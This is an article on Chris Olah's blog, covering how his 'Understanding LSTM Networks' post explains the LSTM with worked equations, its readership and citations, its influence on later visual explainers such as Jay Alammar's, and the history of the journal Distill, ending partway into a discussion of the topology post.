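# colah's blog: its reception and its influence on how machine learning is taught

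## The blog and how its best-known post explains

colah's blog is the personal website of Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, who used it in the mid-2010s to publish illustrated essays on how neural networks work. The best known of them, *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), explains the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. At the time, LSTMs lay behind almost all the striking results that networks with a memory had produced in translation, speech recognition and image captioning.

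Olah has no university degree. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he traced his start in the field to Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise for it. A talk at Google then led to an internship at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, that lasted two years. Olah later led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

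The main run of essays lasted only from April 2014 to October 2015. It began with *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), which Olah posted as "an experiment in doing research openly", and ended with *Visual Information Theory* (2015). The posts in between covered convolution, pictures of high-dimensional data, and backpropagation, the standard method for training a neural network. They also included *Data.List Recursion Illustrated* (2015), a picture guide to list functions in the programming language Haskell for programmers who have trouble telling them apart. Olah estimated that most of his articles took between 50 and 200 hours. In March 2017 he stopped writing deep learning articles for the site and moved that work to Distill, an online journal he helped to found.

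Olah told 80,000 Hours that he aimed his illustrations at the machine learning community and regarded them as a contribution to the field itself. The LSTM post likewise assumes some technical background. It uses "vector", "sigmoid" and "tanh" without defining them, so it best suits students and programmers who have met neural networks before but not LSTMs. It puts intuition first, using a picture, an analogy or a simple case before the formal derivation or in place of it.

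### The problem of long gaps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Data enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds a second list, and applies a squashing function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. In *Visualizing Representations*, another of his posts, Olah describes the middle layers as warping and reshaping the data until it is easier to classify. Training repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

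A plain network of this kind keeps nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary of what it has seen to the next step. In the simplest version a single layer does all the work:

$$h_t = \tanh(W \cdot [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the summary from the previous step, the square brackets join the two lists end to end, and $W$ and $b$ are weights.

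Olah uses two sentences to show a limitation of recurrent neural networks (RNNs). A network can predict the last word of "the clouds are in the sky" from the few words just before it. In "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", the nearby words suggest that the last word is a language, but predicting which one requires the word "France", which may be much further back. In principle an RNN can carry that information across the gap, and a person could choose weights by hand to do this for a toy problem, but Olah writes that in practice RNNs don't seem to be able to learn such weights.

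He doesn't explain why, but he names the researchers who worked out the reasons in the early 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and then Yoshua Bengio with colleagues. The main reason is that training sends a correction backwards from the wrong guess through each earlier step, which multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.5, about a millionth of the correction is left after twenty steps, too little for the network to learn anything about "France".

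### The walk through the LSTM

The order of the post is a large part of its method. Olah starts with the reader, who understands each word of the essay based on the words before it. He then shows the loop that gives an RNN its memory and unrolls it into a row of identical networks, each passing a message to the next, which makes the loop look much less mysterious. He introduces the LSTM only after using the France sentence to show what it is for. Before explaining how it works, he presents two figures, with captions saying that the repeating unit has a single layer in a standard RNN and four interacting layers in an LSTM, and he tells the reader not to worry about the details yet.

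Next he defines the notation. Each line carries a whole vector, or list of numbers. A pink circle is an operation applied number by number, such as addition, and a yellow box is a layer with its own weights. Two merging lines join their lists end to end, and a forking line sends a copy down each branch. The reader can then follow every later version of the diagram without learning new symbols.

The line running along the top of the diagram represents the cell state, the list of numbers that the LSTM carries from step to step as its memory. Olah compares it to a conveyor belt, on which information travels unchanged unless gates remove it or add to it. A gate is a learned filter made of a sigmoid layer followed by a multiplication. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a multiplier between 0, which lets nothing through, and 1, which lets everything through.

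The walk-through explains the diagram one part at a time, highlighting each part and showing its equation beside it. The cell state is a list of numbers, but a single number, such as 0.8, can stand in for the whole list.

The forget gate comes first:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f \cdot [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)$$

Olah's running example is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its cell state might hold the gender of the current subject so that the program can choose the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the program should forget the old gender. A forget gate value of 0.5 would reduce a stored value of 0.8 to 0.4.

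The network then needs something to put in its place. This takes two layers, an input gate and a tanh layer that proposes candidate values:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i \cdot [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i)$$

$$\tilde{C}_t = \tanh(W_C \cdot [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_C)$$

Newcomers tend to confuse the candidate with the input gate. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021), a tutorial paper, describes the candidate as the change to the cell state and the gate as what sets the magnitude of that change. In Olah's example, the candidate is the gender of the new subject. If the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is -0.2, the amount to add to the cell state is -0.18.

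The update itself has no weights of its own. It only carries out what the gates have settled:

$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. So the new state is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (-0.2) = 0.4 - 0.18 = 0.22.

Last comes the output, a filtered version of the state:

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o \cdot [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

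The tanh of 0.22 is about 0.217, and an output gate of 0.6 reduces that to about 0.13. The state of 0.22 carries over to the next step, while the 0.13 is the output and also feeds the next step's gates. If the forget gate had been 1 and the input gate 0, the state would have stayed at 0.8 for as long as the gates kept those values, which is the behavior the conveyor belt comparison describes.

*Brownian ReLU(Br-ReLU)* (2026), a paper that proposes a different squashing function for the LSTM, lists the same six equations with a line on the role of each. (It uses separate weights for $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ where Olah joins the two lists, but the arithmetic is equivalent.) This format is probably better for a reader who already knows the network, because it takes half a page and is easy to check code against. A newcomer has to keep six unfamiliar symbols in mind before learning what any of them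 does. Olah seems to have written for the newcomer. Near the end, after he has shown all the equations, he remarks, "Written down as a set of equations, LSTMs look pretty intimidating."

The gender example explains well what gates are for, but it is not a finding about what LSTMs do with language. Olah writes only that the cell state "might include" the gender of the subject, and he presents no trained network that stores it there. At the output step, the example also switches from gender to number, because the form of the coming verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural.

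The post explains one complete standard LSTM before it covers any variants. Olah says that almost every paper at the time used a slightly different version, which must have made the literature a bad place to start. The first variant he describes adds "peephole connections", which give the gates the cell state as an extra input. Another replaces two gates with one, so that the network forgets a value only when it has a new one to store. The gated recurrent unit, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, also combines these gates and merges the cell state with the output. Olah cites a comparison by Klaus Greff and colleagues that found the popular variants to be about equally good, so a reader can learn just one of them without missing much.

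The post doesn't connect the conveyor belt to the trouble with training, though the connection follows from the update equation. Along the belt, a small change in $C_{t-1}$ changes $C_t$ by exactly $f_t$ times as much, so the forget gate is the factor that shrinks the correction at each step. With the gate at 0.99, 82% of the correction remains after twenty steps, compared with a millionth in the plain RNN above. Olah's picture represents this fairly, and he writes that information flows along the line very easily. But a reader who stops at the picture learns how an LSTM keeps a memory, not why it can learn to keep one. The post uses the picture in place of a derivation here, whereas the 2014 topology post followed its image of layers that stretch and squish space with a theorem and a proof.

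### Olah's account of good explanation

Olah described his theory of explanation to 80,000 Hours six years after the LSTM post, so it is better read as a reflection on what had worked than as the plan he wrote from. It starts from a puzzle about experts, who will put great effort into an explanation that nobody can follow. When they are told this, they revise it and make it worse, though the new version seems perfectly clear to them.

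Olah hypothesizes that experts have two things their readers lack. The first is room in working memory. Experts know the terms by heart, while readers have to keep them in working memory as they read. Olah, who notes that he is not a psychologist, estimates that it has about seven slots. Experts who hear that a passage is unclear usually add detail, which fills the reader's remaining slots. The second is motivation, because experts already know why the hard parts are worth the effort.

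Olah proposes reducing how much readers must hold in mind, without watering down the idea. Diagrams help because they arrange the pieces in space, where the reader can look at them again instead of remembering them. Notes on equations help too, as do reminders in the margin, fewer new terms, and a structure in which no passage depends on something many pages back. The LSTM post follows most of this advice. It uses the France problem to motivate the LSTM before describing how it works, has a notation key that readers need to learn only once, and puts each equation next to the part of the drawing it describes. Beyond good execution, Olah thinks an explanation needs a clear way of thinking about the subject, but he had little advice on finding one beyond staying annoyed with his own understanding until it felt right.

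He also argued that explaining well is worth the effort because it lets a field grow larger before it breaks up into specialities. In a field of $n$ people, the work of explaining grows in proportion to $n$, because each person explains their own results once, but the work of understanding grows with $n^2$, because each person has to follow everybody else. Growing from ten people to a hundred raises the number of explanations from 10 to 100, but the number of readings from 90 to 9,900. Olah and Shan Carter had already made the same case in their 2017 essay *Research Debt*.

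Olah credited his ability to do this to a rare mix of skills. He thought it "very plausibly" true that for a while nobody in the world had a better combination of illustration skill and machine learning knowledge, though he considered neither exceptional on its own. The claim rests on his word, but it fits how small the field was when he joined Google Brain, which then had about 30 people.

Besides drawing diagrams, Olah practised explaining LSTMs in two seminar series he taught on neural networks, as he notes in the acknowledgments to *Understanding LSTM Networks*. Nielsen had similarly used a seminar to try out his textbook. Olah thanks his seminar participants for their patience and Cho for "extremely thoughtful correspondence about my diagrams".

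## Readers, citations, translations and courses

On 27 August 2015, the day Olah published his LSTM post, Google AI (2015), the company's AI account on Google+, shared a link to it. The account told followers that a "Google intern" was explaining why and how LSTMs "work so well", and took most of its introduction from Olah's opening paragraphs. The archived copy doesn't show views or clicks, so the number of readers the link brought is unknown, but it gave the post a large company's endorsement, which most personal blogs never get.

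### Readership

The two best-known readership figures come from Olah. In a side note to *Research Debt*, he and Carter wrote in March 2017 that over 100,000 people read his average blog post. They used the number to show the value of small improvements, since saving each of those readers one second saves about 30 hours in all. Four years later Olah told 80,000 Hours that the LSTM tutorial was his most-read piece and that people had read it "several million times".

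He didn't say what he counted as a read, or over what period. Website statistics usually count page views, so a student who returns to the diagrams five times may count as five reads. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, introduced the blog as having attracted "millions of readers", but several million reads could come from fewer people. The figures also don't distinguish people who read the whole post from people who copied a diagram and left. A copy of *Understanding LSTM Networks* saved from a web browser's reading mode gives an estimated reading time of 13 to 16 minutes, but it isn't known how many visits lasted that long.

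The 2017 average is also easy to misread, because one very popular post can raise it and Olah gave no breakdown by post. For example, if the blog had fifteen posts, one with a million reads and the other fourteen with 40,000 each, the average would be 104,000.

Together, the two figures hint that at least half of the LSTM post's reads came after March 2017. Fifteen posts averaging 100,000 reads would make 1.5 million for the whole blog by that date, so if the LSTM post alone had reached three million by 2021, at least 1.5 million of its reads came later. This estimate is rough, since "over 100,000" could mean a good deal more and the number of posts is a guess. If it is about right, readers kept arriving in large numbers after 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that later replaced LSTMs in most language models.

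Olah probably had access to his site's statistics, and he mentioned both numbers while arguing for something else, so the order of magnitude is probably right. A more precise estimate would require traffic records.

He also told 80,000 Hours that the LSTM post's place at the top sometimes made him feel "a little bit sad". He didn't explain why, but perhaps he cared more about other work. The post is a tutorial on a design that other people invented, and elsewhere in the interview he says he had been obsessed since he was 19 with what goes on inside neural networks.

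Olah had an explanation for how one article could attract so many more readers than others. Most things bring diminishing returns as you improve them, but he thought explanations were partly an exception. A better explanation gives each reader more and also attracts more readers. Once it is better than every alternative, it becomes the one people pass on, and its audience can jump from hundreds or thousands to a million. If Olah is right, the LSTM post could have been only slightly clearer than its rivals and still have taken most of their readers. Its millions of reads are therefore good evidence that it became the default explanation of LSTMs, but much weaker evidence of how well it explained them.

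### The "billion-dollar blog"

The blog got new attention in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) based its estimate on the founders' holdings and the offering price of $83 a share.

By the end of the month, people online were calling Olah's site the "17.8-billion-dollar blog". The nickname appears in Jay's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* (roughly, "20 billion dollars… the most expensive AI self-publishing in history"). Jay retells a viral X post whose author concluded that Olah had managed all this with no degree, just an excellent blog.

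The nickname is a joke about Olah's shares in Anthropic and has no bearing on how many people read the blog or learned from it. The most famous post, the LSTM essay, can't have got Olah into Google, because Google's own announcement shows that he was already an intern there when he published it. He told 80,000 Hours that the engineer Jeff Dean offered him the internship after he gave a talk at Google. His 2014 essays may have helped him get a hearing, though he doesn't claim this. Jay doesn't quite believe the viral version of the story either, and argues that blogging and visualisation were only tools for Olah's real aim of understanding what happens inside neural networks.

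### Citations

Jay also reports that the LSTM post has more than 3,600 citations on Google Scholar, which would be a lot for an essay that never appeared in a journal or at a conference. The average is about 320 a year since 2015, but without a yearly breakdown we can't tell whether the rate has fallen since transformers became dominant.

The figure of 3,600 is second-hand, and Jay is not always careful. The article says Olah explained the gates by merely drawing a few pictures, but the post has an equation next to each part of the diagram. A number copied from a search page is harder to get wrong than a description, so 3,600 is a reasonable working figure for November 2026, though weak evidence on its own.

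Even a count taken directly from Google Scholar would be less reliable for a blog post than for a journal article. A citation index has to match references in thousands of papers to the same work. This is fairly easy for a journal article, which has a volume number, page numbers and usually a DOI, a permanent identifier unique to that article. The LSTM post has none of these and no suggested citation. One writer might list the author as "Olah, C." and another as "colah". Some will copy the title from the browser window, where it ends in "colah's blog", and others will put only a web address in a footnote. The count will be too low if the index treats these as separate works, and too high if it merges references to different posts.

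Olah's later work avoids this problem, perhaps because he learned from it. *Research Debt*, which he and Carter published in the journal Distill, has a DOI and ends with a citation that other authors can copy. ML Anthology, a scholarly index, has since provided a ready-made citation for *Understanding LSTM Networks*, labelled "Blog post". Its entry uses the essay's first three paragraphs as an abstract, since Olah never wrote one.

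ML Anthology has no citation count for the LSTM post, but its *Olah, Christopher* page lists the post as one of his four publications. The other three are conference papers from 2017 and 2018, and the post is listed separately under "Notable Works". In 2017 Olah and Carter had complained that researchers didn't see explaining ideas as a real research contribution. The index does include the post as a publication, though as a different kind from the papers.

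A citation total also doesn't show why people cite the post. Some may want a source for a diagram. Others may want a definition of the LSTM, and might cite Olah when they should have cited Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced the network in 1997. The programming tutorial *minimal character based lstm implementation* (2018) credits the design to their 1997 paper, notes that descriptions of it are now everywhere, and recommends Olah's post for its "particularly nice diagrams". Because the tutorial is a blog post, academic citation counts may not include its recommendation.

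Most of the post's readers probably never cited it. If the post had three million reads, 3,600 citations would be about one for every 830 reads. The true ratio is likely lower, because Olah's readership figure is five years older than the citation count and so leaves out later reads. Citations can show that researchers found the post worth referencing, but they miss nearly all the students and programmers who only wanted to understand an LSTM.

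### Translations

Translations are the hardest part of the blog's reach to document. Olah lists none in the LSTM post, and the post has no licence, so a careful translator would have had to ask him first. His Distill essay *Research Debt*, however, carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone translate and republish it without asking, as long as they credit the authors.

Jay's article shows that the blog still interested Chinese readers in 2026, but it doesn't mention a Chinese version. Jay gives the title of the LSTM post in English and translates it into Chinese in brackets, so many Chinese readers may know the post by its English title.

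The diagrams should be easy to translate, since most of their labels are mathematical symbols. The running example is harder because it ends with singular and plural verb forms, and Chinese verbs don't change with number. A translator has to explain the English grammar or find a new example. A finished translation is therefore a sign that somebody thought the essay worth several hours of work, though it doesn't show how many people read the translation.

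### Courses

Jay calls the LSTM post required reading in deep learning courses at universities around the world, but doesn't name a course. The documented cases are just two copies of *Understanding LSTM Networks*, one on the website of Stanford's course CS379C and one in the notes folder of a machine learning course at Northeastern University in Boston.

A hosted copy shows that somebody running a course thought the post worth keeping for students, but not that the students had to read it or that the teacher built a lecture on it. A dated syllabus that assigns the post for a particular week would be stronger evidence. A diagram borrowed for a lecture slide would be a different kind of evidence, because a teacher can use Olah's picture and still explain the network in another way.

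Olah's statistics would also not include students who open a copy of the file on a university's server, because they don't visit his site. His count may therefore understate how much reading takes place, though repeat visits may make it higher than the number of readers.

The 2018 archive of Stanford's CS379C also includes a copy of *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), and the file names label both this essay and *Understanding LSTM Networks* as tutorials. The 2016 essay develops a subject that Olah had raised a year earlier at the end of *Understanding LSTM Networks*, where he reports a common opinion among researchers that the next big step after LSTMs would be attention. Attention lets a network choose, at each step, what to look at from a larger collection of information. For example, a network writing a caption for a photograph might look at a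 different part of the picture for each word.

That prediction held up well, which makes the post's later use in courses harder to interpret. The transformer relies on attention and has no recurrent loop, so a course on language models now has less reason to spend a lecture on LSTMs. If a teacher dropped Olah's post from a syllabus in 2025 or 2026, it was most likely because the field had moved away from LSTMs, whatever the teacher thought of the explanation. A teacher who still lists the post has decided that LSTMs are worth teaching and that an essay from 2015 is still a good way to teach them.

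### Books and the Sutskever list

The technical publisher O'Reilly has a short web link to *Understanding LSTM Networks*. Publishers make such links for readers to type in from a printed page, so at least one O'Reilly title probably lists the post as further reading. The link alone doesn't show which title, or how many people have followed it.

*Chapter 12* of an unofficial online book is devoted to Olah's post. It follows a chapter on Andrej Karpathy's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Olah also recommends to his readers. According to the book, Karpathy showed what recurrent networks can do and Olah showed how they work. The chapter also includes material that isn't in Olah's post, such as a rule of thumb that plain recurrent networks forget after about 10 to 20 steps while LSTMs remember for hundreds.

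The chapter also describes Olah's essay as "perhaps the most-read technical blog post in deep learning history". This may be true, but the chapter's opening gives no figures to support it. Confirming it would require comparable counts for other candidates, such as Karpathy's essay.

The book appears to follow a reading list that people attribute to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. If the attribution is right, the list is in effect a recommendation from one of the best-known researchers in the field, though not an independent one, since Sutskever was Olah's colleague at Google in 2015 and Olah thanks him in the acknowledgments for his feedback on the post.

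## Later explainers and the journal Distill

People often credit colah's blog with popularizing the visual explainer, an article that makes its argument mainly through diagrams, animations or interactive figures. Readership figures can't show whether this is true, because people can read an essay without changing how they write. The best evidence would be a later writer naming Olah as an influence. A link to one of his posts shows only that the writer knew the post and thought it worth reading. A similar style is even weaker evidence, since both writers may have learned it from somebody else.

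### Jay Alammar's account of his style

Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) did for the transformer roughly what Olah's post had done for the LSTM. Alammar is a software engineer who took up machine learning after Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. In a podcast interview, Data Science Dojo's *RAG, AI Education & Transformation Within Industry*, he said he began writing posts three months into following tutorials because he wanted some way to tell how much he had learned. He said that putting his name on a public explanation made him read each paper many more times than he otherwise would have.

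Alammar says Andrej Karpathy's essay on recurrent networks got him hooked on language models, because it was the first time he had seen software generate text. He credits his way of explaining to Luis Serrano, a colleague at the online school Udacity. He says talking through lessons with Serrano over lunch was "maybe the most major boost" to how he works.

Olah doesn't appear in that account, or in the reading list in Alammar's early *A Visual and Interactive Guide to the Basics of Neural Networks*, which recommends courses by Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Karpathy, plus a catalogue of network types called the Neural Network Zoo. Even when Alammar recommended an introduction to recurrent networks in *Visualizing A Neural Machine Translation Model*, he chose one by Serrano.

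Alammar may still have read Olah. He wrote the early guide for people with no background, for whom the LSTM post would have been a poor next step. But his own account doesn't support the story that he learned his style from Olah.

In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020), Alammar thanks Olah and eleven others for feedback on drafts. He also uses a method that Olah and colleagues had suggested, non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of positive numbers with a few recurring patterns. Alammar gave a small language model the text "1, 2, 3" and recorded its neurons while it continued counting. A single layer has 3,072 neurons, and their raw activity is too noisy to read. When he reduced it to two patterns, one matched the commas and the other the numbers. Olah's influence here is clear, but it concerns a research technique and dates from two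 years after *The Illustrated Transformer*.

### The two posts side by side

Alammar starts with the transformer as a black box that takes a sentence in one language and returns it in another. He then shows what is inside: a stack of encoders, which read the sentence, and a stack of decoders, which write the translation. Next he shows the two layers inside an encoder, before introducing any arithmetic. Olah also works inwards, but he shows the full LSTM diagram before explaining any of its parts, while Alammar shows the full picture of his hardest layer only after explaining every piece of it.

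That layer performs self-attention, which lets the network draw on the rest of a sentence while it processes one word. Alammar's example is "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", in which the network needs to connect "it" with "animal". For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then scores each word by multiplying the query for "it" by that word's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It divides the scores by 8 and applies softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The output for "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its word's share.

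Suppose "animal" scores 16, "street" scores 0, and there are no other words. Dividing by 8 gives 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The output for "it" is then mostly the value of "animal". Alammar goes through all of this in words before he condenses it into one formula:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. In the original transformer $d_k$ is 64, and the 8 is its square root. Alammar's post is a purer example of putting intuition before mathematics than Olah's writing, because Olah gives his equations as he goes. Alammar told Data Science Dojo that he avoids starting with the mathematics because papers that did so used to intimidate him.

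Alammar's drawings differ from Olah's more than his structure does. Olah draws a vector as a line, without showing its numbers, while Alammar draws it as a row of coloured boxes. A word's vector has 512 numbers, too many to fit, so he uses four boxes for it and three for each of the shorter query, key and value vectors, which is enough to show that they differ in length. The boxes suit a network that mostly multiplies tables of numbers, whereas Olah's lines suit one whose main feature is a memory that flows from step to step.

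Neither writer uses one example throughout. Olah switches from gender to number at the output step, and Alammar switches to a shorter sentence for the arithmetic and then to translating "merci" as "thanks" for training. Both use a pronoun in their main example, but this is probably because pronouns are the simplest case of a word that depends on a distant one.

Alammar warns readers that he will "oversimplify things a bit", but he goes too far when he writes that a word will clearly give the largest share of attention to itself. The arithmetic doesn't require this, because queries and keys come from different weights. In his own example, part of the network focuses on "the animal" while processing "it".

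The two posts share techniques that many good teachers might arrive at separately, such as explaining a system in stages and using a sentence to motivate it. Similar visual notation would be much better evidence of copying, but the posts have little notation in common.

The reach of *The Illustrated Transformer* is also better documented than that of the LSTM post. Its header links to 13 translations in 10 languages and lists Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon among the universities with courses that feature it. The first discussions were small, with four comments on the forum Hacker News and three on Reddit, so most of this audience probably came later. According to a later copy of the post, an expanded version is now a book chapter that covers changes to the transformer since 2017. In 2025 Alammar added a link to a free animated course, *How Transformer LLMs Work*, that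 brings the material up to date.

The post came up again on Hacker News in December 2025, in a thread titled *The Illustrated Transformer* (2025). One commenter called the post the first explanation of its kind and still the best. Another complained that there were now an overwhelming number of transformer tutorials, and suspected that many of their writers were still confused.

### Links and borrowed pictures

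Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, praises Olah much more openly. In the description of his video *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017), he tells viewers to look at Olah's blog, calls the post on topology beautiful, and adds that "honestly all of the stuff there is great". He also recommends Distill to anyone who likes the blog.

However, Olah comes second in that list, after Michael Nielsen's online textbook, which walks through the code behind the example in the videos. Nielsen's book is therefore a source for the content of the series, while Olah's blog is further reading. Sanderson clearly admired the blog, but he doesn't say that it changed how he animates or explains anything.

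Other writers use Olah's posts for specific purposes. indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn*, an interactive tutorial, refers readers to the topology post to see how a network can bend data until a straight line separates the classes. The LSTM programming tutorial that praised Olah's diagrams then draws its own, with different symbols. In *L13 Attention Transformers*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, Dhruv Batra reproduces one of Olah's LSTM pictures with credit and the words "Uninterrupted gradient flow!" Those words connect the picture to training, a link that Olah's post leaves out.

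These examples show that people who teach machine learning know and trust Olah's work, but not that any of them became visual writers because of it. Few people explain in a tutorial where their style came from, so Olah may have had more of this influence than the record shows.

### Where the style came from

Olah named many of his predecessors. The reference list of *Research Debt* includes three works by the interface designer Bret Victor, the earliest of which, *Explorable Explanations* (2011), appeared three years before Olah's first essay on neural networks. Victor wanted readers to be able to change the assumptions in a text and see the consequences. The list also includes Mike Bostock's *Visualizing Algorithms* (2014), which used animation to show how algorithms work, and Tristan Needham's *Visual Complex Analysis*, a mathematics textbook built around pictures.

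Some of Alammar's work looks closer to Victor's than to Olah's. In his beginner's guide, readers train a tiny network by hand, turning two dials until the error in its predicted house prices falls below 799, whereas Olah's LSTM post has nothing for readers to operate. In 2020 Alammar called his interactive figures "explorables", a form of Victor's term, though he may have picked it up from Distill or elsewhere.

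Nielsen brought Olah into the field through his seminars, and Sanderson based an example on Nielsen's code, so anything Olah and Sanderson have in common could come from Nielsen. Karpathy's essay on recurrent networks, which captured Alammar's interest, also appeared about three months before Olah's LSTM post. It seems fairer to describe Olah as an early and unusually skilled member of a group than as the founder of a style.

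### The research debt argument in numbers

Olah and Shan Carter described poor explanations as part of a larger problem they named research debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they write messy code to save time. Research debt also includes clumsy notation and ideas that nobody has finished thinking through. They called the work of clearing it distillation, and argued that it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

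The term "research debt" remained in use after Distill, the journal built around it, stopped publishing. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a guide to the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, Neel Nanda gives "resolve some research debt" as a goal. This is direct evidence of Olah's influence, though Nanda had worked with him at Anthropic and could have learned the phrase from him rather than from the blog.

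Olah and Carter's case that clearer explanations let a field grow larger is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose each of $N$ researchers spends $E$ hours explaining their own work and $U$ hours understanding the work of each colleague. The cost per person is:

$$C = E + U(N-1)$$

If each person in a field spends 10 hours explaining their own work and 1 hour understanding each colleague's, they spend 10 + 19 = 29 hours in a field of 20 people and 10 + 99 = 109 hours in a field of 100. If everyone instead spends 20 hours explaining, and this halves the time needed to understand each explanation, each person in the field of 100 spends 20 + 49.5 = 69.5 hours.

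The extra care doesn't save time in a small field. With 20 people, each spends 29.5 hours, half an hour more than without it, and the two approaches take the same time at 21. But the benefit is considerable in a large field. If researchers can spare 109 hours each, clearer writing lets the field grow from 100 people to 179 before they have to stop following one another's work and specialise.

These hours are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that doubling the effort of explaining halves the effort of understanding, which Olah and Carter don't measure. The model also assumes that everybody wants to understand everybody else, which becomes less realistic as a field grows.

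The same example shows why good explanations might be scarce even if the argument is right. If one person in the field of 100 spends the extra 10 hours and nobody else does, that person's total rises from 109 to 119 hours. The other 99 people save half an hour each, or 49.5 hours in all. The field as a whole saves 39.5 hours, but the explainer is worse off unless somebody rewards the work.

### Distill

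Olah and Carter thought a journal could supply the reward. Distill launched in March 2017 with backing from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. Olah described it to 80,000 Hours as an adaptor between authors, who would submit explanations and interactive articles, and universities, which would see peer-reviewed publications that could count towards a job or a promotion.

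Distill found readers quickly. Distill (2018) reported that by August 2018 its 12 papers had drawn more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views, or about 240,000 views per paper. The papers averaged 23 citations each. The programmer Simon Willison, linking to one of them in *7th November 2017*, called it "another gorgeous paper".

Distill's editors thought the best articles did more than present existing ideas attractively. Their example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique that speeds up the training of neural networks. While building an interactive diagram of it, Goh found gaps in his own understanding and noticed an effect of momentum that surprised him.

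Much of the work of producing such articles fell to the editors, volunteers with full-time research jobs who could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. They also had to decide whether to publish the people they had been coaching. Distill had also planned a prize for good explanations and received 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long. The editors had no process for judging these and had not awarded the prize by August. The number of entries suggests that many people were already explaining machine learning, but that few could do it in Distill's format.

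By 2021 Olah had given up much of the theory behind the journal. He told 80,000 Hours that he no longer thought a lack of reward was the main obstacle to explanatory work. He said that people avoid it because it is hard, and that those who do it anyway are following a passion. Even if a university counted a tutorial as equal to an ordinary paper, the tutorial might take five times the effort, so a researcher who wanted credit would still write the paper.

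He had also misjudged how much a journal would matter to institutions. Some would credit good work wherever it appeared, and the most traditional ones found Distill too strange to count, so a journal's name could change the decision at only a few. Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* fits this view, since universities taught from it even though no journal had published it. ML Anthology lists it too, as a blog post from 2018.

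Critics also accused Distill of favouritism. Few people could make Distill-style articles, and many of those who could were running Distill, so a noticeable share of its papers came from its own editors. An independent editor made the decision on those papers, but critics still called the arrangement corrupt. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, had noted at the launch that most of the authors worked for Google.

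The critics' concern about the structure was reasonable, because even an arm's-length editor in such a small community is likely to know the author. This doesn't show that Distill published weak articles. The complaints may even have cost readers some good ones, because the editors avoided publishing several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. In the note, which Olah drafted with three colleagues, the editors attributed the hiatus to burnout among the volunteers and to conflicting goals. They had wanted to mentor authors but also had to reject them, and to write for the journal while keeping it independent. They concluded that most articles of this kind would do better on their authors' own websites. Wikipedia now describes Distill in the past tense and dates it from 2017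 to 2021.

Distill left its page template free for anyone to use and suggested that authors who still wanted a venue try VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI. In 2022, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, opened a track for blog posts. The workshop and the ICLR track offer the outside review that a personal site lacks, and neither requires a volunteer to spend 50 hours working on another person's diagrams.

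Olah started *Transformer Circuits* with Nanda and other colleagues at Anthropic. It is a self-published series in which they try to reverse-engineer language models into programs that people can read. They named a series of Distill articles on circuits as their inspiration, and released the first paper on their own site with a set of YouTube videos.

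## Does explanation by intuition give understanding?

Large audiences and admiring colleagues can't show that Olah's readers understood neural networks after reading his posts. Readers can follow a picture without being able to use it, or the picture itself can be of little use. The post on topology is a good case for examining the second problem, because other researchers later tested its central idea and Olah eventually judged it himself.

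### A disc inside a ring

Topology studies what stays the same about a shape when you stretch or bend it without tearing it or gluing parts together. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah uses it to ask what a network can and can't do to its data. His main example has two classes of points in a plane, with class A filling a disc of radius 1/3 and class B filling a ring around it, from radius 2/3 to radius 1. The network's last step can only draw a straight line between the classes, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the points until a line can separate them.

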